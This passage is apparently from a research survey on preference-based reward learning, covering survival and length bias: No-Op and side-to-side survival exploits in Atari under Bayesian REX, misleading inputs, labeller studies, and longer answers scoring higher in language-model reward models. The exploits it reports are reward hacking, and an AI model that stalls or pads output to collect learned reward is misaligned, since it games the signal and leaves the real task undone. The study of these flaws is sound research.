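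| Beam Rider policy | True score | Steps | Mean predicted return | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 480.6 | 1,372.6 | 17.1 | 7.9 |
| B | 703.4 | 1,412.8 | 22.7 | 11.9 |
| C | 1,828.5 | 2,389.9 | 45.5 | 24.9 |
| D | 2,586.7 | 2,965.0 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| No-Op | 0 | 99,994 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |

The No-Op policy survived until the emulator timed out and scored nothing, but it had the highest predicted return. The reward model predicted an average of about 0.001 per step for No-Op and about 0.019 for policy D, but No-Op lasted 34 times as long, so its total was larger. Ranking the policies by average reward per step would have put No-Op last.

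The 5th percentile was low because some sampled reward functions scored an idle step as slightly good and others as slightly bad. The cautious estimate was only −0.016 per step, but over 99,994 steps it added up to a large negative return.

### The same test in five games

Brown and colleagues also ran the No-Op policy in four other games. The last two columns of the table show each mean predicted return divided by the number of steps.

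| Game | Steps, D | Steps, No-Op | Return, D | Return, No-Op | Per step, D | Per step, No-Op |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,965 | 99,994 | 57.6 | 102.5 | 0.019 | 0.001 |
| Breakout | 1,021 | 7,000 | 13.9 | 41.2 | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Seaquest | 2,265 | 99,994 | 55.8 | 2,471.6 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Enduro | 3,888 | 3,322 | 526.2 | 245.9 | 0.135 | 0.074 |
| Space Invaders | 848 | 504 | 150.5 | 18.8 | 0.177 | 0.037 |

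The predictions were wrong only in the three games where doing nothing prolongs play. In Breakout, for example, the No-Op policy never releases the ball. In Space Invaders, the aliens soon shoot an idle player, and the predicted return was correctly low.

The reward learned for Seaquest comes closest to a pure step count. All five policies, including No-Op, earned between 0.022 and 0.025 per step, so playing and idling were rewarded at nearly the same rate. The cautious estimate, the 5th percentile, also failed. It was 842.5 for No-Op and 25.3 for policy D, because most of the sampled reward functions gave idle steps a positive reward.

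In Breakout, the cautious estimate was misleadingly low for a strong agent. Brown and colleagues trained this agent on the most probable of the sampled reward functions, and it scored 401 points, against 41 for policy D. Yet its 5th percentile was −370.2, while No-Op's was 1.0. They suggest that the agent's play was too unlike the demonstrations, the best of which scored only 32. A low 5th percentile can therefore indicate unfamiliar behaviour, whether good or bad.

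They then added one game by each of these two policies to the ranked demonstrations, with the trained agent's game at the top and the No-Op game at the bottom. The agent's mean predicted return rose from 98.2 to 606.8, and No-Op's fell from 41.2 to −5.0. In Seaquest, adding a single 3,000-step stretch of idle play, ranked last, reduced No-Op's predicted return from 2,471.6 to −321.7. One long, bad game was enough because it contradicted the idea that every extra step is good. But someone had to know about the exploit to add the example. The paper reports no agents trained on the corrected rewards, so it is unclear whether they would have found other ways to stall.

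### Whether trained agents find the exploit

Brown and colleagues built the No-Op policy by hand, so it shows that an exploit existed but not that training would find it. In Seaquest, the agents they trained on Bayesian REX rewards played for about 2,200 steps and scored 607 and 722 points, although idling would have earned far more learned reward in total. Discounting could explain why they did not idle. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1 per cent of its value, so surviving for 99,994 steps yields hardly more discounted reward than surviving for 2,200.

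In Beam Rider, the trained agents scored more than 5,000 points, while the best demonstration scored 1,332. The agents must have learned more than how to survive, since the No-Op policy survived but scored nothing.

An agent trained with an earlier version of Bayesian REX found a survival exploit in Beam Rider. It moved rapidly left and right to keep its ship between two of the enemies' firing lanes, and so survived for a very long time. Brown and colleagues later used the final version to score the first 2,000 steps of play by this agent and two others. The exploiting agent had the lowest predicted return, 28.8, so the final reward model identified its play as bad when length was equal.

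The same comparison revealed an error that length cannot explain. Over 2,000 steps, an agent trained on a Bayesian REX reward scored 649 points and an agent trained on the true score scored 2,135, yet the first agent's predicted return was higher, at 68.1 against 36.7.

### Cutting games to the same length

One of the researchers played Space Invaders in eight different ways, some deliberately bad. Brown and colleagues compared the predicted returns for the whole games with those for the first 600 steps. The eighth game, in which the player sought out enemy bullets, ended after 266 steps.

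| Behaviour | True score | Steps | Predicted, whole game | Predicted, first 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play well | 515 | 1,225 | 198.3 | 47.8 |
| Shoot only two columns of aliens | 315 | 728 | 56.2 | 34.6 |
| Fire without dodging | 210 | 638 | 44.3 | 40.9 |
| Shoot own shelters | 80 | 712 | 47.0 | 33.0 |
| Flee | 0 | 722 | 45.1 | 31.3 |
| Hide | 0 | 938 | 83.0 | 32.4 |
| Miss on purpose | 0 | 867 | 66.0 | 30.0 |
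| Seek bullets | 0 | 266 | 0.5 | – |

For whole games, ranking by predicted return gives the same order as ranking by length, except that fleeing and shooting the shelters are swapped. Hiding has a higher predicted return than shooting two columns of aliens, although it scored nothing. When length is equal, the three highest-scoring games have the highest predicted returns.

This is strong evidence that length caused the error with hiding, because the reward model and the recordings were the same in both comparisons. But cutting the games did not remove the reward for just being present. Over 600 steps, missing on purpose still earned 63 per cent as much as playing well.

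### Opposite signs from the same demonstrations

The same paper compares Bayesian REX with two other reward-learning methods that used the same demonstrations. One is a group of five T-REX networks trained on segments. The other is a single network trained on whole games with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network to estimate its uncertainty.

In Breakout, the two methods learned opposite step-count terms. Brown and colleagues used both methods to evaluate a trained agent that earned 388.9 points over 13,762 steps and a No-Op policy that earned none over 99,994 steps.

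| Training data | Return, trained agent | Return, No-Op | Per step, trained agent | Per step, No-Op |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segments | −5,389.5 | −39,338.4 | −0.39 | −0.39 |
| Whole games | 822.9 | 6,050.7 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The returns in the top row are relative to policy A, whose games last only about 200 steps, so this adjustment probably makes little difference. With either method, the predicted return of these two policies is almost exactly a fixed amount per step, whether the policy plays well or does nothing.

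A likely explanation is that equal-length segments left the sign of the constant to chance, while whole games favoured a positive value because better Breakout players last longer. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training-example length. Still, T-REX's segments can produce a penalty for long games as well as a bonus, and the segment-trained networks did rank the No-Op policy last.

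### Distractor features without a clock

Tien and colleagues studied misleading inputs more systematically. They tested the arm that had to reach a target, as well as robots that had to feed a patient or scratch an itch on a patient's arm. The table shows how often policies succeeded after training on rewards learned from different numbers of comparisons.

| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 | 52,326 | True reward |
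|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 4.0% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 5.7% | 43.7% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reward models for feeding and scratching failed in the same way as the one for reaching. When trained on the most data, they predicted 98 and 93 per cent of held-out preferences correctly, but they gave the failing policies more reward than the successful ones. The problem was therefore in the learned rewards, not the policy training.

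More data helped greatly on the feeding task but very little on the other two. Larger networks helped consistently only on the feeding task with the largest dataset. In one comparison, a larger network matched the true reward more closely on data like its training data, but less closely in the situations that the trained agent reached.

Removing irrelevant inputs helped in general, but not on the feeding task. The main error on that task involved a relevant input, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. In the training data, the spoon nearly always approached from the front, so moving it back usually brought it closer to the mouth. The model learned to reward moving it back, even behind the patient's head. A time input that is part of the objective could cause a similar error. If every robot in the data starts a job too late, a model may learn that earlier is always better, even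 before the job is ready.

Tien and colleagues also collected comparisons during training. In each of 50 rounds, they added ten trajectories from the latest policy and trained the reward model and the policy further. The reward model's test error was very low, but the policies still performed poorly. In Breakout, by contrast, two ranked games had been enough to correct the predictions for the two policies that played them. It is easier to correct a reward for a known exploit than to make it safe for an agent that keeps searching for new ones.

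None of the input lists includes a clock or a step number. The inputs are positions, angles, velocities, forces, actions and counts of food, and some positions and forces from the previous step. Time played an explicit role only in one experiment on noisy labels, where a simulated labeller gave earlier rewards less weight, so a reward 100 steps before the end counted for about 37 per cent of its value. Tien and colleagues therefore do not measure how often a model would rely on time if given it as an input.

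### Asking labellers for their reasons

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents ReCouPLe, a method that adds a short written reason, such as "the cube is larger", to each comparison. A labeller could use the reason to indicate whether speed mattered.

ReCouPLe turns a trajectory $\tau$ into a list of numbers $\phi(\tau)$, and a fixed language model does the same for the description of the task ($\theta$) and the reason ($\psi$). The reward is $\phi(\tau)\cdot\theta$. The method splits $\phi(\tau)$ into a part that points in the same direction as the reason and a remainder:

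$$\phi_\parallel=\frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_\perp=\phi-\phi_\parallel.$$

Training requires the part of the reward aligned with the reason for a preference to predict that preference by itself. One version also penalises any difference between the two trajectories in the rest of the reward. Suppose the preferred trajectory earns 6 points from size and 4 from colour, while the other earns 2 from size and none from colour. If the reason is size, the 4-point lead in size should be enough to predict the choice. The 4-point lead in colour adds a penalty of 16, its square, so the model learns to stop rewarding colour. A less strict version requires only that the aligned part account for more of the difference than the rest does.

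Hwang and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube in each task always had the same colour, and in testing they swapped the colours. The table shows how often the reward models then predicted the correct preference. Both models in each row trained on the same set of tasks.

| Test | Without reasons | ReCouPLe |
|---|---|---|
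| Pick up larger cube, two training tasks | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| Place larger cube, two training tasks | 82.0% | 94.0% |
| Pick up larger cube from images, four training tasks | 53.3% | 96.0% |
| Push puck, misleading background colour | 36.7% | 79.3% |
| Push puck past wall, misleading background colour | 22.7% | 90.0% |

The first three rows use the strict version, and the last two use the less strict one, which did better with misleading backgrounds. Accuracy at picking up the larger cube was still 78.3 per cent when only a quarter of the pairs had reasons. But when the models trained on four tasks without images, accuracy at pulling the larger cube was lower with the strict version (86.0 per cent) than without reasons (90.7 per cent).

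Some of the reasons that Hwang and colleagues list concern time, such as "makes contact with puck sooner" for the pushing tasks, where speed is a legitimate part of the objective. But the misleading features they planted were the colours of cubes and backgrounds, not timing. All segments within an experiment also had the same length (4, 32 or 64 steps), so differences in length could not mislead the model. Programs generated all the preferences and reasons, so the results do not show whether people would explain their choices accurately.

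The method might reduce reliance on elapsed time when it is irrelevant. If a labeller says that one robot held the puck more firmly, the strict version penalises any difference in reward that comes from elapsed time, provided that the model represents time separately from grip. The method would be less reliable with segments of different lengths. ReCouPLe builds $\phi(\tau)$ by combining the numbers for individual steps, and if it sums them, the part aligned with the labeller's reason can also grow with length. A long segment with a mediocre grip could then score higher than a short one with an excellent grip.

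### The missing test of a step index

The direct way to measure how much a reward model relies on the step number is to train it on the same preferences with and without that number as an input. The papers on T-REX, Bayesian REX and ReCouPLe do not include this experiment, and neither does the study by Tien and colleagues.

Kim and colleagues tested *Preference Transformer* only as a complete model. Policies trained on its rewards outscored those trained on a memoryless reward by an average of 29 points in maze tasks, 21 in walking and hopping tasks and 2 in robot-arm tasks. But the two reward models differ in more than the position inputs, so we can't tell from these gaps how much the position inputs contributed. Even without position inputs, the model's output at each step depends on all the earlier steps in the segment, so the model might still infer how many there had been.

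The comparison of position inputs in *ReWiND* comes closer, but that model was trained to predict a measure of time. A model trained on human preferences might rely less on its position inputs.

Bayesian REX contains a less obvious time signal. One of the tasks used to train its 64 features was to predict the number of steps between two screens from the same game. A single linear layer made this prediction, so if it was accurate, some weighted sum of the features must have risen steadily with elapsed time. The reward is also a weighted sum of these features, so it could depend on elapsed time too. Brown and colleagues observed that many features in Breakout changed as the game went on, acting as a measure of elapsed time. Compared with training the features on rankings alone, adding this task and three others improved results in three of five games. They added all four tasks together, so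 the effect of the time-prediction task is unknown.

An experiment on T-REX's sampling rule could separate the effect of giving a reward model the step number from the effect of how its training segments are chosen. It would train models with and without the step number, using segments chosen either by the original rule or with matching start times. With matching start times, a model would gain nothing from learning a time-based reward that is the same in every game. Changing only the step number in the input would then measure how much each model relied on it. Training agents on the learned rewards in games of variable length would show whether that reliance affects play.

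## Studies of human-labelled segments and their lengths

Most of the experiments so far used labels that a program computed from a known reward. People, by contrast, need time to understand a clip and judge it by their own standards. Clip length can affect their answers in two ways. First, the designer usually picks one length for all clips, which determines how much labellers see before they answer. Second, the two clips in a pair can contain different numbers of live steps, and under a summed reward only such pairs show whether an extra step is good or bad.

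### How long a clip people can judge

Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds to answer the average comparison. They needed a while just to understand the situation in very short clips, but for longer clips, their response time grew roughly linearly with clip length. Christiano and colleagues tried to choose the shortest clips for which this was true. They found that longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame.

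Both findings make sense if each answer is a choice between two options. A longer clip gives the labeller more context, but the answer is still a single choice, and the model has to spread it over more steps. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) makes the same argument for short segments, saying that many short comparisons yield more information than a few long ones with the same total length of video.

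Clips can also be too short to judge. In the game Q\*bert, an agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that the short clips confused the labellers.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) studied the same game in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, using clips of 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. The reward model trained on human labels matched the game score well over stretches of 1,000 steps, but over 25 steps it did not capture whether the agent had covered one tile or two.

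Small per-step errors can average out if some are positive and others negative, but an error with the same sign at every step accumulates. An extra 0.01 per step adds 0.25 to a 25-step clip and 10 to a 1,000-step stretch of play.

Labellers watch clips in real time, but the model scores each clip by summing the reward over its steps. In the robot tasks, a 1.5-second clip contained between 15 and 60 steps, depending on the task. If one clip has a reward 0.1 higher per step than the other, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that labellers will choose it 82 per cent of the time when the clips have 15 steps and 99.8 per cent of the time when they have 60. The number of steps per second therefore affects the scale of the learned reward, even when all clips in a task have equal length.

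### Human preferences in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues' human data come from a game in which a van drives around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50, and either one ends the episode. An ordinary move loses one point, or two on brick. A coin reduces that loss by one point and a roadblock increases it by one. Time is a legitimate part of this objective because every extra move uses fuel.

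Knox and colleagues collected data from 143 online workers, who learned the task's rules as amounts of money, played practice rounds and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments. The researchers removed 58 people for poor scores on a comprehension test and another 35 for preferring a collision with a sheep to no collision. The remaining 50 supplied 1,812 preferences.

Partial return, calculated from the true rewards, predicted these answers with an average loss of 0.62, and regret with a loss of 0.57, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Partial return typically assigned a probability of 54 per cent to the answer people gave, and regret 57 per cent, so neither predicted the answers closely.

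Knox and colleagues also fitted a model that could weight the parts of regret separately. Relative to a weight of 1 for the reward earned during the segment, the value of the final state had a weight of 0.94 and the value of the starting state −0.53. People cared about where the van ended up almost as much as what it had earned on the way, but they adjusted for its starting position only about half as much as regret requires. They could therefore judge two clips differently even when both had the same number of moves and the same fuel cost.

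Knox and colleagues collected the preferences in two stages, the first of which supplied 1,437. In every first-stage pair, both segments had the same number of live steps, and if both reached an ending, it was the same ending. The resulting policies were scored on a scale where 0 matches random driving and 1 is optimal. When the models were trained only on first-stage preferences, the regret model's policy scored 0.999 and the partial-return model's scored −12.7.

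Hitting a sheep subtracts 50 points, while losing a point per move forever adds up to a loss of 1,000 at the discount factor of 0.999 used in the evaluation. A score as low as −12.7 therefore suggests that the van kept driving and never finished, which is survival bias.

Knox and colleagues ran the second stage only to help the partial-return model. They added pairs in which only one segment reached an ending, and pairs in which both reached the same ending but one got there earlier. When they removed only the pairs with early-terminating segments from the full dataset, the scores were again −12.7 and 0.999. With all the data, both models produced near-optimal policies whenever they had about 180 or more preferences. With fewer, the regret model succeeded more often.

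### Why a few unequal pairs mattered so much

A constant added to the reward for every step cancels in all 1,437 of the first-stage comparisons, so they contain no information about whether an ordinary move is good or bad. The early-terminating pairs contain a lot of this information because one segment in each pair is a copy of the other without its first one or two moves, so the comparison depends only on those moves.

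Suppose each move carries a one-point penalty, labellers judge by partial return, and there are 25 pairs of each kind. If the other rewards are known, the standard error of the estimated constant is about 0.25, so 50 answers are enough to distinguish a one-point penalty from no penalty. More first-stage pairs would not have reduced that error, however many people had labelled them.

The extra pairs prevented endless driving even though people's answers fitted regret better than partial return, possibly because of how the model averaged rewards. If the van drives straight to the destination, the original and the copy both have zero regret, so a labeller who judges by regret should be indifferent. A partial-return model fitted to that answer would give a good move zero reward. When the skipped moves are bad, the same labeller prefers the copy, which makes the estimated reward negative. The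 model in this study gave every ordinary move on the same surface the same reward, so it would learn an average of the two cases, which is below zero.

### Early endings that are also failures

A difference in length is less informative when the outcome also differs. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used the same delivery game but generated most segments from random moves, as a practical system might. In 72 of their 500 pairs, one segment ended in fewer than three steps and the other lasted the full three. Even so, the partial-return model often failed to produce a near-optimal policy.

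How a segment ends could explain this. When labellers compare an early crash with three ordinary moves, they choose the longer segment, and the model can fit that choice by lowering the reward for a crash, raising the reward for an ordinary move, or both. When they compare an early delivery with three ordinary moves, they choose the shorter segment, and the model can fit that choice by lowering the reward for an ordinary move. If random driving ends at a sheep more often than at the destination, the early endings as a group will push the model towards survival bias.

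Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested part of this explanation. They added 50 segment pairs in which the vehicle reached the destination early in one segment and was still driving after three steps in the other, and they calculated the labels from the true rewards. The partial-return model then produced near-optimal policies more often at every dataset size, while the regret model's results hardly changed. They conclude that the partial-return model needs both segments that end early in success and segments that end early in failure.

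The researchers' method of excluding careless labellers also strengthened the link between segment length and preference. They removed everyone who had ever preferred a segment ending at a sheep to one that didn't. This rule and a comprehension test together removed 19 of 49 people in one experiment and 33 of 60 in another. None of the remaining labellers had ever chosen a segment cut short by hitting a sheep over a longer one that avoided it. The rule is sensible in this game, but it guarantees that length predicts the answer in those pairs.

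### What different instructions changed

The study mainly tested whether instructions could make people judge by partial return or by regret. In one experiment, the screen displayed each segment's partial return or regret. In another, labellers learned to calculate one of these quantities and practised using it. In a follow-up, labellers had this training in the delivery game and then labelled segments from a different game about a spaceship. The last experiment changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?", and the alternatives asked which path had better immediate outcomes or reflected better decision-making.

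The table shows the percentage of answers that agreed with each rule, with and without the intervention designed to encourage it.

| Intervention | Partial return: without | Partial return: with | Regret: without | Regret: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the quantity | 48.6 | 75.3 | 55.9 | 75.8 |
| Train labellers | 53.7 | 75.5 | 68.8 | 75.4 |
| Train, then change game | 60.0 | 86.3 | 72.9 | 72.6 |
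| Change the question | 54.8 | 65.2 | 69.9 | 68.7 |

Instructions had a large effect on how often people judged by partial return. Changing a single question raised agreement with partial return by about ten percentage points but had no significant effect on agreement with regret, which was already high. People also found regret more natural. Those trained on regret averaged 6.3 on a seven-point scale of how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, compared with 4.2 for those trained on partial return.

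In the delivery game, people trained to judge by partial return gave answers that fitted the partial-return model much better than those of untrained labellers. However, the rewards learned from the trained labellers' answers led to near-optimal policies less often. Training labellers cannot supply comparisons that are missing from the dataset.

The experiments with trained labellers and changed questions had only nine or ten people per condition. They show that wording affects whether people consider what happens after a clip, and therefore whether they judge a clip more favourably for ending close to the goal. None of the instructions mentioned speed or duration, so the results do not show how easily a designer could make labellers ignore elapsed time.

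### Deaths in Montezuma's Revenge

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores rooms full of traps, and the main difficulty is finding the way to the next points. Ibarz and colleagues hired labellers to compare clips of the game and told them to judge only what they could see. The labellers penalised deaths, although dying does not lower the game score. The agent trained on their labels did clearly worse than one trained on labels computed from the score.

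Ibarz and colleagues blame this result partly on the penalty for dying and partly on the game's sensitivity to labelling errors. They also found that labellers preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This preference created what they call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

A penalty for death could discourage an agent from exploring, because a labeller who watches for 1.7 seconds sees the death but rarely sees the points a risky jump makes possible later. The experiment did not test this penalty separately, so we can't tell how much of the poor result the penalty caused.

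Labellers also need a rule for time after a death. Christiano and colleagues told theirs to treat a visible death as definitely bad, but a clip starting after the death as average play. Knox and colleagues instead gave steps after an ending a reward of zero. Under the first rule, the whole penalty for dying falls on the moment of death, which suited agents that received no signal when an episode ended. In a task that ends at death, an agent with positive average rewards would also lose future rewards, so the rule would penalise the death twice.

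### One common length for all clips

Knox and colleagues tested seven segment lengths between 1 and 20 steps in 30 random grid worlds. A program labelled the segments by partial return or regret, and a model based on the same measure learned from the labels. For datasets of 3 to 3,000 comparisons, they ranked the lengths by the share of grid worlds with a near-optimal policy and measured how closely this ranking matched the order of the lengths themselves. The table shows the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ), where 1 would mean that longer segments were always better.

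| Model | Labels without noise | Labels with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Regret | 0.25 | 0.47 |

All the correlations except the one of 0.25 were statistically significant, but Knox and colleagues considered the improvement for regret minor. With noiseless labels, the two models performed about equally well at 20 steps, and the regret model did better at most of the shorter lengths.

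These results do not show that longer segments make better use of a labeller's time, because the researchers held the number of comparisons constant, not the number of steps. A dataset of 3,000 comparisons contains 6,000 steps if the segments are one step long and 120,000 if they are 20 steps long. Reading the longer segments takes effort for a person, though not for a program.

The sweep also mixed the effect of a common length with the effect of unequal lengths within a pair. The segments consisted of random moves, so longer ones had more chances to end early. A one-step segment cannot end before its last step, but if each move had a 5 per cent chance of ending the episode, about 10 per cent of three-step segments and 62 per cent of 20-step segments would. Longer segments therefore produced more pairs of unequal length, which are the pairs that determine the per-step constant. This could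 explain why the partial-return model, which needs such pairs, gained more from longer segments than the regret model did. A test with the same share of early-terminating segments at every length would separate the two effects.

Assmus and colleagues studied what length to give all segments in a method that has no reward model and updates the policy directly from comparisons. They assume that labellers add up the discounted rewards in a segment and add a rough guess of how well the agent will do afterwards. Discounting makes an error in this guess matter less after a longer segment. With a discount factor of 0.99, the error has 91 per cent of its full effect after a 10-step segment and 37 per cent after a 100-step one.

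Longer segments can also produce extreme weights in the policy update. For each step, the method divides the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action by the old policy's, then multiplies these ratios to get the segment's weight. If the new policy is 10 per cent more likely to take each action, the weight is 2.6 for 10 steps but almost 13,800 for 100. The method limits how far each ratio can differ from 1, which reduces this growth but also distorts the estimate.

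Assmus and colleagues derive a bound on the estimation error which implies that segments should be neither too short nor too long. In a small experiment, both extremes led to worse policies. The best length depends on the task and on how fast the policy changes, so these results don't give a length that other systems could copy. They also don't cover unequal lengths, because both segments in a pair always have the same length and the theory assumes a task that never ends.

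Their sampling rule picks early segments more often, in line with the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, a segment starting 200 steps into the episode is only 13 per cent as likely to be picked as the first segment. But the rule draws both segments in a pair the same way and, unlike T-REX's rule, doesn't place the better one later in the episode.

### Clips cut from existing recordings

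Public human-labelled datasets for offline robot and maze tasks, including the ones that Kim and colleagues used, consist of clips cut from existing recordings. Anyone who trains on such a dataset needs to know how its designers handled clips near the end of an episode. If a robot completes its task 30 steps into a 50-step clip, a designer could leave the clip out, pad it, or move its start back so that it ends with the episode.

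Leaving out such clips keeps all live lengths equal, but labellers see few or no completed tasks, and the comparisons cannot determine the per-step constant. Moving the start back keeps the completed task in view, but every clip that shows a completed task then comes from the end of an episode, so a model that receives the step number as input could use a late step number as a proxy for completion.

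The effect of padding depends on what fills the gap. If the extra steps have a fixed reward of zero, the pair helps determine the constant, as in the delivery game. If the padding repeats the final frame, the model adds that frame's reward 21 times. If labellers value completion at 10 points, the model can then fit their answers with a reward of only 0.48 for the final frame. When training episodes end on completion, the agent collects this reward once and gets far less than the labellers intended.

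Successful episodes are also shorter in some tasks, such as mazes, and longer in others, such as walking. Pooled data from both kinds of task could show no overall preference for short or long clips, even if length strongly predicts the label within each task.

### An audit on invented numbers

A simple audit can test whether an apparent preference about length is actually a preference about outcomes. In an invented example, people have compared 1,000 pairs of clips of a robot arm, and the clips in each pair differ in their number of live steps. Someone who hasn't seen the labels has recorded whether each clip shows the completed task. The audit predicts that people chose the shorter clip in every pair.

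| Pairs | Number | Rule correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clip completes the task | 600 | 492 | 82% |
| Both or neither complete it | 400 | 208 | 52% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |

The rule that labellers prefer the shorter clip is right 70 per cent of the time overall, but it does little better than chance when both clips have the same outcome. This suggests that labellers are responding to completion rather than speed. They prefer completed tasks, and robots that complete the task tend to produce shorter clips.

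The most useful pairs are those in which the completed clip is the longer one, because a preference for completed clips and a preference for shorter clips then predict different choices. Suppose that the completed clip is shorter in 510 of the 600 mixed pairs, and labellers choose it in 485 of them (95 per cent). In the other 90 pairs the completed clip is longer, and labellers choose it in 83 (92 per cent), so its length makes little difference. Without pairs like those 90, the mixed pairs could not show which of the two preferences explains the labels.

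Labellers could still care about duration even though they chose the shorter clip in only 52 per cent of same-outcome pairs. Suppose that in 200 of these pairs both robots succeed, and labellers choose the shorter clip 132 times. In the other 200, both robots drop the object, and labellers choose the shorter clip only 76 times because they prefer a robot that holds on for longer. The total is still 208 out of 400 because the opposite preferences largely cancel out, so an audit should report successes and failures separately.

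Sampling error could also hide a small preference. With 400 independent answers, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 47 to 57 per cent, and it is wider if a few people supplied most of the answers. If the true figure is 57 per cent and the clips differ by ten steps on average, the corresponding step-count term is about 0.028 per step in favour of shorter clips. This term barely affects a comparison, but it adds up to 14 points over 500 extra steps in an episode.

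Comparing only clips with the same outcome also removes any effect that duration has through the outcome. If a slow robot fails because the clip ends before it has finished, its slowness influenced the label, but the audit would attribute that influence to completion. Whether that attribution is right depends on whether the clip ended at a real deadline, which would make speed part of the task, or at an arbitrary cut.

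The audit also cannot establish what labellers meant. A result near 50 per cent could come from people who don't care about speed, or from people who care but didn't notice the difference, since people tend to neglect duration when they judge experiences. Asking them would help, but a stronger test would show one group of labellers a recording and another group the same recording with a few seconds of harmless waiting added. Both groups would compare it with the same third clip. Quality and outcome would be identical in the two versions, so any change in the answers would come from the added time. The shortened copies that Knox and colleagues made come close to this, but the cuts removed moves that could themselves be good or bad.

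That test covers only the labels. Even if its result is clear, a model trained on them might still use segment length as a substitute for completion, especially if its input doesn't show whether the object is in place.

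## Length bias in reward models for text and agents, and trials of removing it

Language models provide the best-measured case of a learned reward that depends on length. Each token a model writes is a step, so an answer's length in tokens is its step count, which a program can measure exactly. Answers to the same question vary in length, and developers have collected very large numbers of human comparisons between them.

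Because the policy usually receives one score for the whole answer, length bias in text comes from what the reward model has learned to score highly and not from summing over steps. Much of the earlier theory therefore doesn't apply, including the need for early-terminating segments, absorbing states and fixed horizons. Comparisons still leave part of the score undetermined, because adding a number that depends only on the question changes none of them, but this does no harm. Training typically maximises the score minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$, the best policy is

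$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

A number that depends only on $x$ multiplies the probability of every answer by the same factor, so it cancels.

A reward model's preference for length affects the policy trained on it. If the score rises by $a$ for each token, the policy responds exactly as it would to a constant reward of $a$ per step. With $a=0.001$ and $\beta=0.1$, training multiplies by 2.7 the odds of an answer with 100 extra tokens relative to an equally good shorter one. Comparisons between answers of different lengths contain information about $a$, so the results on confounded inputs carry over to text. The reward model needs training examples of long bad answers and short good ones, it may use length in place of something it cannot observe, and its accuracy on held-out comparisons is a poor guide to the policy it will produce.

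### How closely scores follow length

Singhal and colleagues (2023) reported in *A Long Way to Go* that longer answers accounted for most of the reward gained in training. A reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement over the starting model. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) plotted reward against length for 4,000 answers and found that longer answers tended to score higher.

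Newer reward models differ even in the direction of their length bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a concise correct answer of about 170 words and a verbose correct answer of about 480 words. An unbiased model would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was concise or verbose. The oldest model, based on DeBERTa, preferred the correct answer much more often when it was verbose. Several newer models preferred it less often when it was verbose, and sometimes chose a concise wrong answer instead. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

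A simple correlation between score and length would have missed the penalty that some newer models put on verbosity. On RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, the rank correlation was 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B, one of those newer models, and 0.61 for the DeBERTa model. Longer answers in the test may be better on average, so a model can penalise length and still give them higher scores.

Correlations also depend on which answers one compares. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used the same five reward models to score answers to AlpacaEval, a set of general requests. The correlation between score and length averaged 0.32 in absolute value when they pooled the answers to all the requests, but 0.10 when they compared only answers to the same request. Some requests call for long answers that also tend to score highly, which raises the pooled figure. Training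 can change a policy's answers but not the requests it receives, so the smaller figure is the better guide to what training will reward.

Recent measurements of how much training lengthens answers also vary. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) found that average length rose from 198 to 261 when they trained a policy on an uncorrected reward model. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment with a newer reward model, it rose only from 192 to 204 tokens, although they capped answers at 256 tokens during training. Unlike the 2023 experiment with a length-only reward, neither measures how much of the improvement came from extra length.

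People often prefer longer answers. Bu and colleagues found a positive correlation between length and human ratings in all four online forums they examined, which covered academic life, cooking, baking and legal advice. The correlation was stronger in some forums than in others. They argue that someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old wants detail, while someone who asks what makes garlic taste hot wants a direct reply. But these correlations don't show that people value length itself, since a longer reply may also be more complete.

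Length is hard to separate from quality in comparisons because, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out, answers that are both complete and succinct are rare. They add that the best length depends on the task. A text can be too long for a summary but too short for a story. A single bonus or penalty per token cannot represent this, because it always favours either the longest answer or the shortest.

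### Length penalties

The simplest remedy subtracts a fixed amount for each token. Lamparth and colleagues used the reward

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{n(y)}{100},$$

where $n(y)$ is the number of tokens, and trained a small Llama model with four random seeds for each value of $\lambda$. They tested general knowledge with multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and with open questions (TriviaQA), and asked the model to state its confidence in its answers to the open questions.

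| Measure | Before training | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
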